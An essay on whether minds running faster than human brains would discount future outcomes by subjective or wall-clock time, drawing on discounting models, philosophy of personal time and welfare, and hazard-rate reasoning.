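# Whether fast minds discount the future by subjective or clock time, and whether that makes them impatient

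## What discounting is, and why a fast mind has two clocks to choose from

Time discounting means giving an outcome less weight the further away it is. Someone who would rather have $100 today than $100 next year discounts the future. Economists measure this with a discount rate, the proportion by which an outcome's present value falls for each unit of delay, usually stated per year. The unit needs little discussion for humans, because everyone does about the same amount of living and thinking in a year.

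Suppose a computer ran a human-like mind a thousand times faster than a brain. Wall-clock time is time as ordinary clocks measure it, and subjective time is time as the mind's own processing counts it. Subjective time equals wall-clock time multiplied by the mind's speed-up, s. Here s = 1,000, so the mind would live through 1,000 subjective days, or about 2.7 years, in one wall-clock day. If it discounts the future at 3 percent a year, the rate is ambiguous until we specify which kind of year. With wall-clock years, the mind would barely discount a reward due tomorrow, but with subjective years it would treat that reward as nearly three years away and one due next month as a lifetime away.

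Some writers imagine far larger speed-ups. *Subjective Relativity, Time Dilation and Divergence*, an essay on the discussion site LessWrong, estimates that the brain takes about a thousand ticks of its fastest neurons to produce one second of thought. Circuits that needed the same number of ticks but ran at a billion ticks a second would think a million times faster. Such a mind would live a subjective year roughly every thirty seconds, and light would seem to it to travel at about the speed of a jetliner. Nobody has built such hardware, and according to the essay it would need significant innovations. The range among animals is much smaller. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that compares the welfare of different species, estimates that their rates of subjective experience differ by at most a factor of a hundred, with humans near the middle.

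### Discount rates, half-lives and changes of mind

The standard model is exponential discounting. An outcome that would be worth A if it came at once is worth

V = A·exp(−ρt)

if it comes after a delay t, where ρ is the discount rate. At ρ = 3 percent a year, $100 due in a year is worth about $97 now, and $100 due in fifty years about $22. The discount half-life, the delay at which an outcome counts for half as much as an immediate one, is ln 2/ρ, or 23 years. A planning horizon is the delay beyond which outcomes hardly affect present choices. An exponential curve has no sharp edge, so the horizon depends on what counts as "hardly"; if the threshold is 1 percent of full value, the horizon is ln 100/ρ, or about 154 years.

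Paul Samuelson introduced this model in 1937, in a five-page article on measuring utility, the satisfaction a person takes from income. His main concern was measurement. Fievet (2021), in *Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility*, shows that he brought in decisions over time because they force a person to compare differences in satisfaction, and a unique scale of utility requires such comparisons. Samuelson called it "completely arbitrary" to assume that people maximise a discounted sum of this kind. Economists adopted the model anyway. Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002), in *Time Discounting and Time Preference*, credit its success to its simplicity and its likeness to compound interest, and say that empirical research played no part.

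They also object that a single discount rate combines several motives. A person may care less about next year's outcome because she doubts it will arrive, because she expects her tastes to change, or simply because it is later. Only the last of these is pure time preference, and it doesn't have to follow the same clock as the others.

A constant rate has the advantage of time consistency, meaning that a person who ranks two dated options today will rank them the same way later unless she learns something new. At date t, the ratio of the weight on an outcome at T₂ to the weight on one at T₁ is exp(−ρ(T₂−t))/exp(−ρ(T₁−t)) = exp(−ρ(T₂−T₁)). This ratio does not depend on t, so the passage of time cannot change the ranking. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, proved that only a constant rate guarantees this when weight depends on distance from the present.

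Strotz distinguished weighting a future pleasure by its date from weighting it by its distance in time. He might give special weight to champagne on September 26 because that was his birthday, or he might weigh it by how far away the day was. The distinction matters for fast minds because speeding up a mind puts more subjective time between it and the champagne without changing the date.

A constant discount rate fits human choices poorly. In 1981 the economist Richard Thaler asked people how much money they would need later for it to be worth as much to them as $15 now. The median answers, as Frederick and colleagues report them, were $20 in a month, $50 in a year and $100 in ten years. Those answers imply annual discount rates of 345, 120 and 19 percent. A hyperbolic curve, V = A/(1 + αt), fits better because its discount rate starts high and falls as the delay grows.

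It also allows changes of mind. With α = 0.2 per day, a person offered $100 on one day or $110 the day after prefers the $110 when the $100 is more than five days away, but switches to the $100 when it is closer. Strotz called people who never notice this pattern in themselves spendthrifts. Others notice it and bind themselves in advance, as Strotz did by taking his salary in twelve instalments instead of nine, although he could have earned interest on the money.

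Thaler's numbers make the decline in human discount rates with delay look more certain than it is. When Frederick and colleagues excluded studies with horizons of a year or less, they found no sign of a further decline in the rest. In 2001, Daniel Read found roughly equal rates for three successive eight-month intervals, but people discounted less over the full two years than the three intervals combined implied. Interval length may therefore explain some of the apparent decline.

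### From one clock to the other

Let a mind with speed-up s discount at rate ρ per subjective year. A wall-clock delay of t years contains st subjective years, so

V = A·exp(−ρ·st) = A·exp(−(sρ)·t).

A rate of ρ per subjective year is therefore a rate of sρ per wall-clock year, and a rate of r per wall-clock year is a rate of r/s per subjective year. The table applies this conversion to a mind that discounts at 3 percent per subjective year.

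| Speed-up s | Wall-clock length of a subjective year | Rate per wall-clock year | Half-life by the wall clock | Delay at which an outcome counts for 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 year | 3% | 23 years | 154 years |
| 1,000 | 8.8 hours | 3,000% | 8.4 days | 56 days |
| 1,000,000 | 32 seconds | 3,000,000% | 12 minutes | 81 minutes |

At a continuous discount rate of 3,000 percent a year, value falls by about 8 percent a day. Over a wall-clock year the discount factor is exp(−30), so a benefit of a trillion units a year from now is worth less than a tenth of a unit today.

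If the same mind instead discounts at 3 percent per wall-clock year, not per subjective year, its half-life is still 23 wall-clock years. Those years contain 23,000 subjective years at s = 1,000 and 23 million at s = 1,000,000. Measured against its own experience, this mind is more patient than any human has ever been.

At a constant speed, converting between subjective and wall-clock time only stretches or squeezes the discount curve. A mind that discounts exponentially on one clock also does so on the other, and it is equally time-consistent on both. A hyperbolic curve also keeps its shape, with α multiplied by s. In *The Fragility of Time*, Ebert and Prelec (2007) use the formula V = A·exp(−(at)ᵇ), where a measures impatience and b measures how sensitive a person's valuations are to differences in delay. With b = 1 the curve is exponential. Moving from subjective to wall-clock time replaces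 a with sa and leaves b unchanged. The choice of clock therefore affects how steeply a mind running at constant speed discounts, but not whether it will keep to its plans.

Economists never had to choose between the two clocks because all their subjects ran at s = 1. Samuelson's model implicitly assumes this. In its solution, whether a person spends early or late depends on her discount rate minus the interest rate, and the subtraction makes sense only if both rates are measured on the same clock. Banks pay interest by the calendar, so a mind at s = 1,000 that discounts at 3 percent per subjective year would have to compare a discount rate of 3,000 percent per calendar year with an interest rate of a few percent.

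Thaler's median respondent was indifferent between $15 now and $100 in ten years. At s = 1,000, ten subjective years last 3.65 wall-clock days, so a sped-up copy of that respondent who discounted entirely by subjective time would be indifferent between $15 now and $100 in 3.65 days. That looks absurd, and one reason may be that the original answers reflected more than time preference. Some of the gap between $15 and $100 probably came from doubt about whether the money would arrive after ten years, and that doubt should be much smaller over four days, however fast the recipient thinks.

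### Running faster, and time only feeling longer

The s in these formulas counts processing, but people also use "subjective time" for how long a stretch of time seems, which can vary separately. Half an hour in a waiting room may seem longer than half an hour with a friend, though the brain runs at its usual speed in both. Cognitive scientists commonly explain such differences by how much attention a person pays to the passage of time, as Phillips (2012) notes in *Attention to the Passage of Time*. Ebert and Prelec cite research in which people typically underestimated how long an event lasted, but gave longer estimates when the experimenters had directed their attention to duration beforehand, so felt duration changed while s stayed at 1.

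The reverse can also happen. Imagine an emulated person, a software copy of a human brain, living in a simulated house, with the computer running both a thousand times faster. An afternoon in the house would still feel like an afternoon. The person would notice the speed only by looking through a window onto the outside world, where people in the street would hardly seem to move. Lee (2013), in *Subjective Duration*, starts from a more familiar example, the slow-motion replay. The comparison is only partly useful, because someone watching a replay sees slow events but does no extra thinking per minute, whereas the emulated person does a thousand minutes' thinking in every minute that passes in the street.

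Measuring subjective time by processing is simplest when the fast mind is a copy of a human, because s is then how many times faster the copy runs the same computation. A mind built very differently has no such baseline, so any value of s rests on an analogy. *The Subject in Subjective Time*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests a looser definition, the rate of cognitive processing relative to external stimuli, which could cover both cases. Felt duration is a less well-founded measure. In *Welfare and Felt Duration*, Mogensen grants the intuition that a sufferer's welfare depends on how long a pain feels, not how long it lasts by the clock, but argues that we know of no satisfactory way to make sense of subjective duration. Anyone who thinks a fast mind would discount by how long a delay feels therefore has to explain what that feeling consists in and show by experiment that it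 affects choices.

### What "impatient" can mean

Calling a fast mind impatient can mean that it has a high discount rate, so it gives up a great deal later to get a little now. It can also mean that the mind loses a lot by waiting, because it could have done or gained much in that time. Or it can mean that the mind acts after little thought, before getting information or permission that a patient mind would judge worth waiting for.

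Discounting is easy to confuse with opportunity cost and boredom. The LessWrong essay on subjective relativity argues that fast civilisations would turn inward instead of expanding to other stars, because the opportunity cost of expansion rises in proportion to their speed. It weighs that cost against "discounted returns", so a steep discount rate and a valuable alternative use of resources both contribute to its conclusion, but it does not separate their effects. Several readers replied that the essay treated AIs like bored humans, since an AI with a reason to wait can wait. That reply answers an argument from boredom but is weaker against the argument about resources, because a rocket uses material that could have built more computers at home.

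Each kind of impatience can occur without the others. A mind at s = 1,000 with a discount rate of zero still loses 2.7 subjective years of work if it must sit idle for a day until a part arrives, but it loses almost nothing if it has other work to do. A mind that discounts steeply can still be careful, because at that speed a subjective week of deliberation takes ten minutes of clock time, and at 3 percent per subjective year the delay reduces the value of whatever is at stake by less than a tenth of a percent. A man who discounts the future so little that he saves for his grandchildren may still be too hasty to read his pension contract before signing it.

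Whether speed makes a mind impatient depends largely on which clock it discounts by, and there are three views on that. The first is that a mind discounts by its own subjective time, so speeding it up makes it care less about any given future date. The second is that discounting reflects risks and horizons in the outside world, which follow wall-clock time however fast the mind runs. A fast mind would then be extremely patient as measured in its subjective time. The third is that a mind discounts by whatever clock its design or training gave it, so speed alone does not determine how patient it is.

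## The view that a mind discounts by its own subjective time

The simplest example of this view comes from cryonics, the practice of freezing people after death in the hope that later medicine can revive them. Suppose a woman spends 1,000 years frozen, lives another 72 years in her revived body, and then moves into a computer that runs her mind a thousand times faster. People who discuss such cases online have asked whether, before she is frozen, she should discount her future by clock years, which they call sidereal years, or by subjective ones. Those who favour subjective years say she should not discount for the frozen centuries, because she does not live through them. The 72 bodily years count the same either way. On their view, each clock year she spends as software counts as a thousand years.

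This amounts to adding up her speed over the whole period. If s(t) is her speed-up at wall-clock time t (0 while frozen, 1 in her body, 1,000 in the computer), the subjective distance to a date T is

τ(T) = ∫₀ᵀ s(t) dt

and an experience at T gets the weight exp(−ρτ(T)). At a discount rate of 1 percent a year, the two clocks give her these weights:

| Moment | Wall-clock distance | Weight by wall-clock time | Subjective distance | Weight by subjective time |
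|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waking from the freeze | 1,000 years | 0.000045 | 0 | 1 |
| End of bodily life | 1,072 years | 0.000022 | 72 years | 0.49 |
| After one year as software | 1,073 years | 0.000022 | 1,072 years | 0.000022 |

The two clocks match in the last row because a thousand frozen years and a thousand fast ones happen to cancel. Before that point they differ greatly. If she discounts by wall-clock time, her whole second life is worth almost nothing to her, but by subjective time the frozen years don't reduce its value, because she will wake up as soon as she closes her eyes.

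Few people care about their thawed selves, but this is weak evidence for either side. Some people suggest it is because humans already think as the wall-clock column describes, but anyone who doubts that cryonics works has another reason not to care.

A better argument for subjective time is that speeding up a copy together with its simulated surroundings doesn't change its choices. Suppose the software woman lives in a simulated house that runs as fast as she does, and she has to choose between a small slice of cake after lunch and a large one after dinner. The computer goes through the same steps in the same order at s = 1 and at s = 1,000, so she chooses the same slice. If she discounted by wall-clock time, she might choose differently at the higher speed, because dinner would come sooner. A faithful copy of a human therefore discounts simulated delays by subjective time, even if no one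 designed it to. The argument doesn't cover delays in the outside world. If she knows her speed and learns that a parcel will arrive from outside on Thursday, she has information the original never had, and she could discount the wait by either clock.

### Personal time

Philosophers have studied a related question about pain. A patient wakes in hospital with no memory of the day before, and either had a ten-hour painful operation yesterday or will have a one-hour one tomorrow. Many people would hope for the ten hours, because those would be over. Karhu (2022), in *What Justifies Our Bias Toward the Future?*, argues that this preference follows personal time, the order of events within a person's own life, rather than external time. Someone who will travel to the year 1350 tomorrow and suffer there for ten hours dreads it as much as suffering at home, although 1350 is in the past. Someone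 who suffered in his youth and has since moved to the fourteenth century cares very little that, by external time, the pain is now centuries ahead of him.

These cases concern whether an event is past or future, but discounting depends on how far off it is. Karhu addresses distance in a separate pair of cases. In one, you spend a day unconscious in a deep freeze; in the other, you spend a hundred years. Either way, it will seem to you that no time has passed, and you will suffer ten hours of excruciating pain on waking. Karhu predicts that almost everyone would be indifferent between the two as far as the pain itself goes, though he reports no survey. He treats this only as circumstantial support for his claim about past and future, but it bears more directly on discounting than the earlier cases do, since it implies that a century's delay by the clock need not make the pain any more distant.

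The restriction to the pain itself sets aside risk and similar reasons. The freezing cases are meant to isolate pure time preference, which *Against a Normative Asymmetry between Near- and Future-bias* calls near-bias.

Personal time is not quite the same as subjective time. In *What Time-travel Teaches Us About Future-Bias*, Kristie Miller takes the notion of personal time from the philosopher David Lewis and describes it as time measured by the traveller's wristwatch, or by how much food she digests and how many particles decay in her time machine. These measures all agree for a time traveller, but not for a fast mind. If a computer runs someone at s = 1,000 for a day, the computer and a watch lying on top of it age by one day, while the person inside lives through 2.7 years and owns a simulated watch that shows it.

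Karhu's freezing cases favour the simulated watch. If the sleeper's wristwatch kept running in the freezer, it would tick for a hundred years, and the sleeper supposedly wouldn't care. So the distance that matters there must have something to do with mental processes. But the cases compare two delays that nobody lives through, so they support only the claim that time without experience doesn't count. It takes a further step to conclude that a thousand times more experience per day puts tomorrow a thousand times further off. That step is natural if distance is the amount of experience between now and then, but someone could reject it by saying that a delay counts at its full clock length unless one sleeps through it.

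Miller doubts that personal time explains the bias. She imagines an offer in which, if you accept one unit of pain tomorrow, someone will change the past so that you had five units yesterday; if you refuse, you will have had seven. She tentatively predicts that you would accept, for a total of six. Karhu says he would readily take the seven. He also cites a 2021 study by Latham and colleagues in which laypeople still preferred past pain when they believed they could affect it, though less strongly. Neither philosopher thinks that external time explains the bias.

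### Becoming a different person

Another argument starts from why anyone would care less about a later self. The philosopher Derek Parfit held that what matters in survival is psychological connectedness, the links of memory, intention and character between a person at one time and a person at another. Connectedness comes in degrees, so concern for a later self might reasonably vary with it. Karhu discusses a similar idea from Jeff McMahan, who uses it to explain why people may care less about what happens to them after severe dementia, even if they believe the patient will still be them.

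If connections weaken over time, the likely causes are forgetting, new experiences and changes of mind. These depend on how much a mind processes, so a faster mind should drift from its present self in less clock time. A frozen mind shouldn't drift at all, since the woman who thaws after 1,000 years has the same memories and tastes she had when she was frozen.

In a review of *Time Biases*, by the philosopher Meghan Sullivan, one reader guesses that the self of a decade from now is about 75 percent "me". If connectedness falls exponentially, the rate is −ln(0.75)/10, or 2.9 percent per subjective year, close to the 3 percent used earlier for illustration. At s = 1,000, the mind's connectedness to its present self would fall to 75 percent in 3.65 wall-clock days and to 50 percent in about nine.

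Human impatience doesn't fit this pattern. Sullivan examined several possible measures of connectedness, and the reviewer is convinced that they don't explain our normal attitudes to our future selves, but thinks Sullivan gave up the search too early. The median answer in Thaler's survey gives a month's delay a weight of 75 percent, the same weight the reviewer gives to a decade, even though people don't change as much in a month as in a decade.

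Connectedness also depends on how much a mind changes, which subjective time measures only roughly. A software mind that kept every memory and never revised its tastes would remain fully connected through a million subjective years, and on this argument it would have no reason to discount them. A copy of a human, who forgets and changes at the human rate per subjective year, would discount much more. So the argument for discounting by subjective time is strongest for minds most like ours.

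### Fast astronauts

In relativity, the length of a delay depends on which clock measures it. Cowen (2007), in *Caring about the Distant Future*, imagines a spacecraft travelling so close to the speed of light that its crew returns to Earth millions of years later, hardly aged. If we discount the crew's well-being by Earth's calendar, their safe landing has almost no value today and isn't worth the fuel. Suppose five years pass on board and a million on Earth. At 3 percent a year, the landing has a weight of 0.86 by the ship's clock and exp(−30,000), effectively zero, by ours. Cowen thinks it would be odd to care less about a crew because they fly faster, and most readers will probably agree.

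His own conclusion is that we shouldn't discount well-being for distance in time at all, any more than for distance in space. Someone who wants to keep a positive rate can use the crew's clock instead, as a defender of subjective time would. This works for the astronauts, whose clock runs between now and the landing, but not for people who are not yet born. Cowen points out that our great-great-grandchildren "are not sitting around, waiting impatiently" for their benefits. No subjective time passes for them before they exist, so their own clocks give no reason to discount what happens to them.

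Cowen allows that a person may want her steak dinner sooner rather than later, and leaves open whether that is rational. He objects to extending this kind of impatience from choices about one's own life to choices about everybody's lives. The Daily Omnivore's *The Theory of Interstellar Trade* (2012) quotes him as saying that travellers could in effect lower their time preference by spending money on fuel, since hardly any time would pass for them before their savings matured.

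### Whether subjective time matters in itself

All of this assumes that it matters how much a mind lives through. Mogensen denies that it matters for welfare, and argues for this by asking what felt duration could consist in.

One theory is that time seems to slow down when our thoughts speed up relative to events outside. A student whose steering failed at 60 miles per hour recalled that the few seconds before the car stopped had seemed like five minutes. Mogensen finds the theory plausible as an explanation of such reports, but he doesn't see why a pain should be worse merely because the sufferer's other thoughts run faster. On a rival theory, experience comes in separate frames, like a film, and an event feels longer when it contains more of them. More frames would mean more pain if there were unconscious gaps between them and a higher frame rate filled the gaps. The pain would then be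 worse only because it filled more clock time, and if a frame lasts x milliseconds and a gap y, it could be worse by a factor of at most 1 + y/x, however fast the mind runs.

Many people find thought experiments about simulations more persuasive than theories of felt duration. In Mogensen's version, tiny probes record everything that happens in the nervous system of a woman called Simone. After her death, engineers simulate her life several times at different speeds, with one run taking less than an hour and another taking decades. Every copy has the same experiences in the same order and can't tell how fast she is running, so each life may seem to contain the same amount of happiness and suffering.

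Mogensen replies that whether the copies can tell their experiences apart depends on how we match the moments of one experience to those of the other. If we match them by the clock, the experiences differ, and if we match them by subjective time, we assume what we wanted to prove. We could instead call two experiences indistinguishable if there is any way of pairing their moments such that the subject can't tell the paired moments apart. But suppose a mind with almost no memory feels a constant pain, in one case for one second and in another for two. Pairing each moment t of the shorter pain with moment 2t of the longer one makes the two indistinguishable by this definition, yet the longer pain is surely worse.

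The example is less decisive than it seems, because it doesn't specify how much happens in the brain each second. If the longer pain involves twice as many neural events, it is worse by either clock. If it involves the same events at half the speed, the example is a smaller version of Simone's case, and someone who thought her copies equally well off could say that the two pains are equally bad.

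Mogensen also considers the argument that the copies must be equally well off because they perform the same computation. The Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, specifies a sequence of steps but not how long each one takes. He answers that this is a known limitation of the model, since real minds work in real time. A commenter responding to Mogensen on the Effective Altruism Forum thinks the argument works without the model. If two identical brains undergo the same physical events, but one does so twice as fast, the intuition that they are equally well off seems to survive without depending on any theory of computation.

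A further reply combines the simulations with the freezing cases. Lowering a processor's clock speed mostly lengthens the wait between one step and the next. If a hundred years of unconscious waiting adds nothing to a life, then many tiny waits shouldn't add anything either, and the slow Simone has lived no longer than the fast one. This reply works only if experience stops during the waits, and nobody knows whether it does. Mogensen allows that consciousness might instead work like a modern display, which holds each image until the next one arrives. In that case the slow Simone would be in pain throughout the waits.

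*The Subject in Subjective Time*, a draft thesis written partly in reply to Mogensen, relies on a case from the cartoon *Rick and Morty*. You wake in an arcade and learn that your whole life so far was a game that took a few minutes. Your friends shrug it off because you were only in there for a few minutes. The draft contrasts this with a game that merely implants decades of false memories, which most of us would more readily dismiss. It then disputes Mogensen's claim about the speed of thought. When only some of our thoughts speed up, we notice our mind racing. If the thoughts that do the perceiving, which the draft identifies with the person, also sped up, we would notice a slow world instead. The draft rejects what it calls the container view, on which well-being is a quantity that some stretch of time contains. It prefers the "subject view", on which well-being matters because it happens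 to someone, and more happens to a given amount of subject when the mind is faster.

I find the draft more convincing about what subjective time is than about why it should matter. Its author concedes that the intuition is easier to feel than to justify.

### Welfare and preferences

Mogensen's conclusion is about how bad a pain is for the person who has it. A discount rate describes what a mind prefers, and a mind could discount by subjective time even if he were right and doing so were a mistake. His paper also concerns the length of an experience, whereas discounting concerns the length of the wait before it. One could consistently hold that an hour of pain is equally bad whatever the mind's speed and that a day is a long wait for a fast mind.

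In a 2023 working paper, Mogensen considers the reply that the choice between subjective and clock time is a matter of taste, like chocolate or vanilla. He answers that even philosophers who base welfare on our preferences usually exclude those that rest on a misunderstanding of their object, and he thinks we won't care about subjective time once we see what it consists in. This argument would count against a fast mind that discounted by subjective time because it thought felt duration was deeply important. It has less force against a copy of a human that discounts this way because the original did.

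The two questions do interact when a mind values its life as a whole. Suppose a mind expects a steady level of happiness u for as long as it can foresee, and discounts at ρ per subjective year. If its happiness also adds up by subjective time, its future is worth

∫ u·exp(−ρτ) dτ = u/ρ,

which at 3 percent is the equivalent of 33 undiscounted years at any speed. If happiness adds up by the clock, as Mogensen's argument suggests, the integral is

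∫ u·exp(−ρst) dt = u/(sρ),

and at s = 1,000 the same future is worth 12 days. The mind would still make the same choices within its own life, since everything in it shrinks by the same factor. But it would weigh its own future against anything outside at a thousandth of the value, purely because someone had sped it up. Anyone who accepts Mogensen's conclusion therefore has a reason to be wary of subjective discounting, even though his paper isn't about it.

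### One's own experiences and the rest of the world

Nearly every case so far has involved something that happens to the mind itself, such as waking up, suffering or eating cake, but many goals concern the world outside the mind. A commenter on *The Subject in Subjective Time* reports caring about subjective time because of their own state and about objective time because of the state of the world, since missing a stretch of time means missing the chance to change something.

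Suppose a retired forester wants an oak wood to be standing in fifty years, whether or not she lives to see it. She has two software copies, one running at s = 1 and one at s = 1,000, and both want the same trees at the same date. At a discount rate of 3 percent per subjective year, the slow copy gives the wood 22 percent of its full weight, while the fast copy gives it exp(−1,500), a decimal with more than 600 zeros before the first nonzero digit. It is hard to see why how much thinking a copy does in the meantime should affect how much the wood matters.

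The formula τ(T) also gives strange results after a mind dies. No more subjective time accumulates, so τ stays constant, and an outcome ten years after the death gets the same weight as one ten thousand years after it. Someone making a will would discount for the years until their death but not for any years after it. Some might accept that, but it is not what people mean by impatience.

Karhu thinks the split arises because our bias toward our own future depends on how our present selves relate to our later ones, and no such relation connects us to other people's lives. In one of his examples, Amy had five hours of painful surgery yesterday and faces five more tomorrow. Betty faces four hours today and five tomorrow. A single dose of a drug can shorten tomorrow's operation by an hour for one of them. Karhu suspects that almost everyone would give it to Amy, whose surgery totals ten hours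 against Betty's nine, although Betty has nine hours still to come and Amy has five. The studies he cites have mixed results on whether people are this neutral. In one, by Caruso and colleagues, most participants were indifferent to whether a stranger's bad experience was past or future. In several by Greene and colleagues, most wanted it to be over.

If Karhu is right, a fast mind could discount its own experiences steeply without discounting anyone else's. An emulated woman running at s = 1,000 has arranged to have dinner with a friend on Saturday, five days away, which is nearly fourteen years for her. Discounting at 3 percent per subjective year, she would value the dinner about two thirds as much as if it were today. But if the friend were having an operation on Saturday, she could care as much about it going well as if it were this afternoon.

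## Discounting follows risks and horizons outside the mind

If the forester's fast copy discounts by subjective time, she gives almost no weight to an oak wood fifty years away because she thinks fast, not because of anything about the wood. A reader of *Subjective Relativity, Time Dilation and Divergence* rejected the assumption that a machine able to do a century's thinking in a day would care as little about tomorrow as we care about the next century. The reader suggested that the machine's "natural" discount rate would depend on how long it expects to last and on its planning horizon, the point at which its expectations about its surroundings become "no better than guesses".

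Cannell, who wrote the essay, replied that he hadn't meant to tie the discount rate to subjective time. He tended to agree that for most agents the rate and the horizon probably depend on expected lifetime, but he found it difficult to show why this should always be so. His hesitation seems right, because an agent's lifetime limits only what it wants for itself. The forester can care about what happens to the oaks long after she dies. The reader was describing the moment when a machine expects "indexical utility flows to cease", meaning the end of whatever it values as happening to itself.

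For goals that do end with the agent, the effects of speed and lifetime on impatience can cancel. Another reader agreed that thinking a million times faster would make someone very impatient, but expected living a million times longer to offset this. Suppose a woman and her copy at s = 1,000 both expect to last another fifty wall-clock years, which is 50,000 subjective years for the copy. If each sets her discount rate in inverse proportion to her remaining subjective lifetime, the copy's rate per subjective year is a thousandth of the original's, and their rates per wall-clock year are equal.

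A planning horizon can come from the limits of prediction, without any discounting. The forester may care fully about the year 2400 and still ignore it when she chooses between planting on the north slope and the south, because she can't tell which will do better by then. Her fast copy can think about soil and climate for a thousand times longer, which may improve her forecasts somewhat. But the copy has the same rainfall records and has to wait just as long for next year's rain.

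The horizon also depends on how quickly a mind's surroundings change, and those surroundings may include other fast minds. A third reader of the essay gave the example of electronic markets, where machines decide so quickly that conditions at one market change before news of them can travel more than a few kilometres. A mind surrounded by such machines could have a short planning horizon in clock time even if it ran slowly.

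### Whether distance in time matters by itself

Many philosophers think a rational person has no pure time preference. Sidgwick (1907) wrote in *The Methods of Ethics* that "Hereafter as such is to be regarded neither less nor more than Now". He treated a person's good as a whole made up of the goods at different moments of a life, and found it as self-evident as a mathematical axiom that one shouldn't prefer a smaller present good to a greater future one.

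Sidgwick allowed that a present good may deserve preference because it is more certain, and that a week ten years from now may matter more than this week if we will then have greater means or capacities for happiness. The second allowance applies to a woman whose computer will speed her up to s = 1,000 next month. Each week after the change will contain 19 subjective years for her. If welfare adds up by subjective time, which Mogensen denies, she has a reason to care far more about one of those weeks than about this one, even though she is neutral about time.

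In her short essay *Time Biases*, Sullivan (2014) thinks it is rational to discount an experience for the chance that it won't happen, and that caring less about later things may be a useful shortcut for doing so. But she cleaned her gutters to put off writing the essay, and she also delayed a filling, even though she was very confident that she would have to write the essay eventually and that her toothache would get worse if she waited. She says she would need "very strange subjective probabilities" to explain these delays as discounting for risk.

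Her book turns this into two arguments, which *Time Biases*, a review by Campbell (2019), summarizes. The first relies on what she calls the Success Principle, that a rational agent prefers her life from now on to go as well as possible. Take a mind at s = 1,000 that discounts at 3 percent per subjective year and must choose between 10 units of pleasure today and 17 next week. It gives next week's pleasure a weight of 0.56, so it values the 17 units at about 9.6 and takes the 10. Its life then contains seven fewer units of pleasure than it could have. The second is that rational preferences ignore arbitrary differences, and that distance from the present is an arbitrary difference.

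Someone with a pure time preference can answer both objections. She never set out to maximise an unweighted total, so she may accept that her total is smaller without conceding a mistake. Sullivan counts a difference as arbitrary if it gives no prudential reason to prefer one thing to another, but the dispute is over whether distance in time gives such a reason. Even if it doesn't, a preference may be permissible without a reason, as a liking for window seats is.

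Parfit's hospital case raises a different difficulty. If a moment's place in time is arbitrary, it should be just as irrational to prefer ten hours of pain yesterday to one hour tomorrow. Many people find that hard to accept, but Sullivan accepts it. Campbell notes that her two principles then favor opposite choices for the patient, since the ten past hours leave a better life from now on but a worse life overall, and suggests restating the first principle to cover the whole life. Sullivan also rejects the argument from connectedness because she thinks survival is all or nothing. Podgorski (2025), in *Rationality and Time Bias*, observes that common sense treats some ways of caring about time as rational and others as not, but that these attitudes are surprisingly hard to justify.

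The case for neutrality therefore doesn't prove that pure time preference is irrational. It does weaken the claim that there is one correct clock for measuring it, because a person who defends her time preference as a taste can't also say that reason requires her to measure it in subjective years. For a mind that accepts neutrality, the choice of clock doesn't matter for pure time preference, since zero percent per subjective year is also zero percent per wall-clock year at any speed. Such a mind may still discount because of risk, and the right clock then depends on the risk.

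### Combining outside and internal hazards

Dasgupta and Maskin, in *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting*, imagine a blackbird waiting for raspberries to ripen. Crows, which will eat unripe berries, may arrive first and take them all. The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that the crows come, given that they haven't come yet. If it is a constant r, and the ripe berries will be worth V at time T, the bird should value them now at V·exp(−rT). This is the exponential discounting formula, but here r is a hazard rate rather than a preference for the present. A blackbird that thought a thousand times faster would face the same risk from crows each day, so its discount rate per day should not change.

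The same reasoning applies to the woman in the freezer. No subjective time passes for her, but power cuts, bankruptcies and wars still happen. If there is a 1 percent chance each year that something ends her storage, her chance of waking after a thousand years is about exp(−10), or 0.000045. So even with no time preference, she would give her awakening the same weight as if she discounted it at 1 percent per year of clock time.

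Other hazards depend on how much a mind computes. The more a software mind computes, the more chances it has to corrupt a memory, hit a rare bug, or abandon its goals through its own reasoning. Running it faster therefore gives it more of these chances in each wall-clock year.

Let h be the hazard from outside per wall-clock year, m the hazard of internal failure per subjective year, and δ the rate of pure time preference per subjective year. In a short wall-clock interval dt the mind lives through s·dt subjective years. If the hazards are constant and independent, its chance of getting through the interval is (1 − h·dt)(1 − ms·dt), and time preference multiplies the value of what comes after by (1 − δs·dt). Over t wall-clock years these factors multiply to give

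V = A·exp(−[h + s(m + δ)]·t).

The combined rate per wall-clock year is h + s(m + δ). Suppose h is 1 percent, m is 0.01 percent and the mind is neutral about time, so δ = 0. At s = 1,000, the rate is 1 + 1,000 × 0.01 = 11 percent a year, and ten of the eleven percentage points come from internal failures. The table gives the results at other speeds.

| Speed-up s | Rate per wall-clock year | Share from internal failures | Half-life by the wall clock | Half-life in subjective years |
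|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.01% | 1% | 69 years | 69 |
| 100 | 2% | 50% | 35 years | 3,500 |
| 1,000 | 11% | 91% | 6.3 years | 6,300 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,001% | 99.99% | 2.5 days | 6,900 |

So whenever m is above zero, speed shortens a mind's horizon in clock time, even if its preferences contain no impatience. Internal failure becomes the main source of discounting once s exceeds h/m, which is 100 in this example. In subjective time, the mind becomes more patient as it speeds up, but its half-life can't exceed ln 2/m, or about 6,900 subjective years, because by then it will probably have failed from within.

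The result depends heavily on m, which nobody has measured for a mind that has run for thousands of subjective years. At s = 1,000, m would have to be under one in a million per subjective year to keep internal failures below a tenth of the outside hazard. If a mind fails mostly because of things like worn cables and overheated rooms, which don't depend on how much it thinks, those failures belong in h and speed hardly matters.

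Discounting also depends on what the mind wants. The forester's copies don't need to survive for the oaks to grow. If the copies are neutral about time and fire has a 1 percent chance of destroying the wood each year, the slow and the fast copy both give the grown oaks a weight of exp(−0.5), or 0.61. But if the trees needed a copy's care until the end, the fast copy would discount them more because of its higher risk of failure.

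A defender of pure time preference can add it to the same formula. Cavatorta and Groom (2019) similarly treat the chance that a promised payment never arrives as an effect additional to pure time preference. With δ at 3 percent and s = 1,000, time preference contributes 3,000 percentage points to the yearly rate and the hazards contribute 11. An observer couldn't tell these sources apart from choices the mind made at a single speed. Choices at two speeds would help, because h stays the same while the other terms grow in proportion to s. Separating m from δ would take a further test, with rewards the mind was sure to live to receive.

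### When nobody knows the hazard

The blackbird may not know how often crows come. Sozou (1998), in *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*, showed that this kind of uncertainty can produce the falling discount rates seen in experiments on people.

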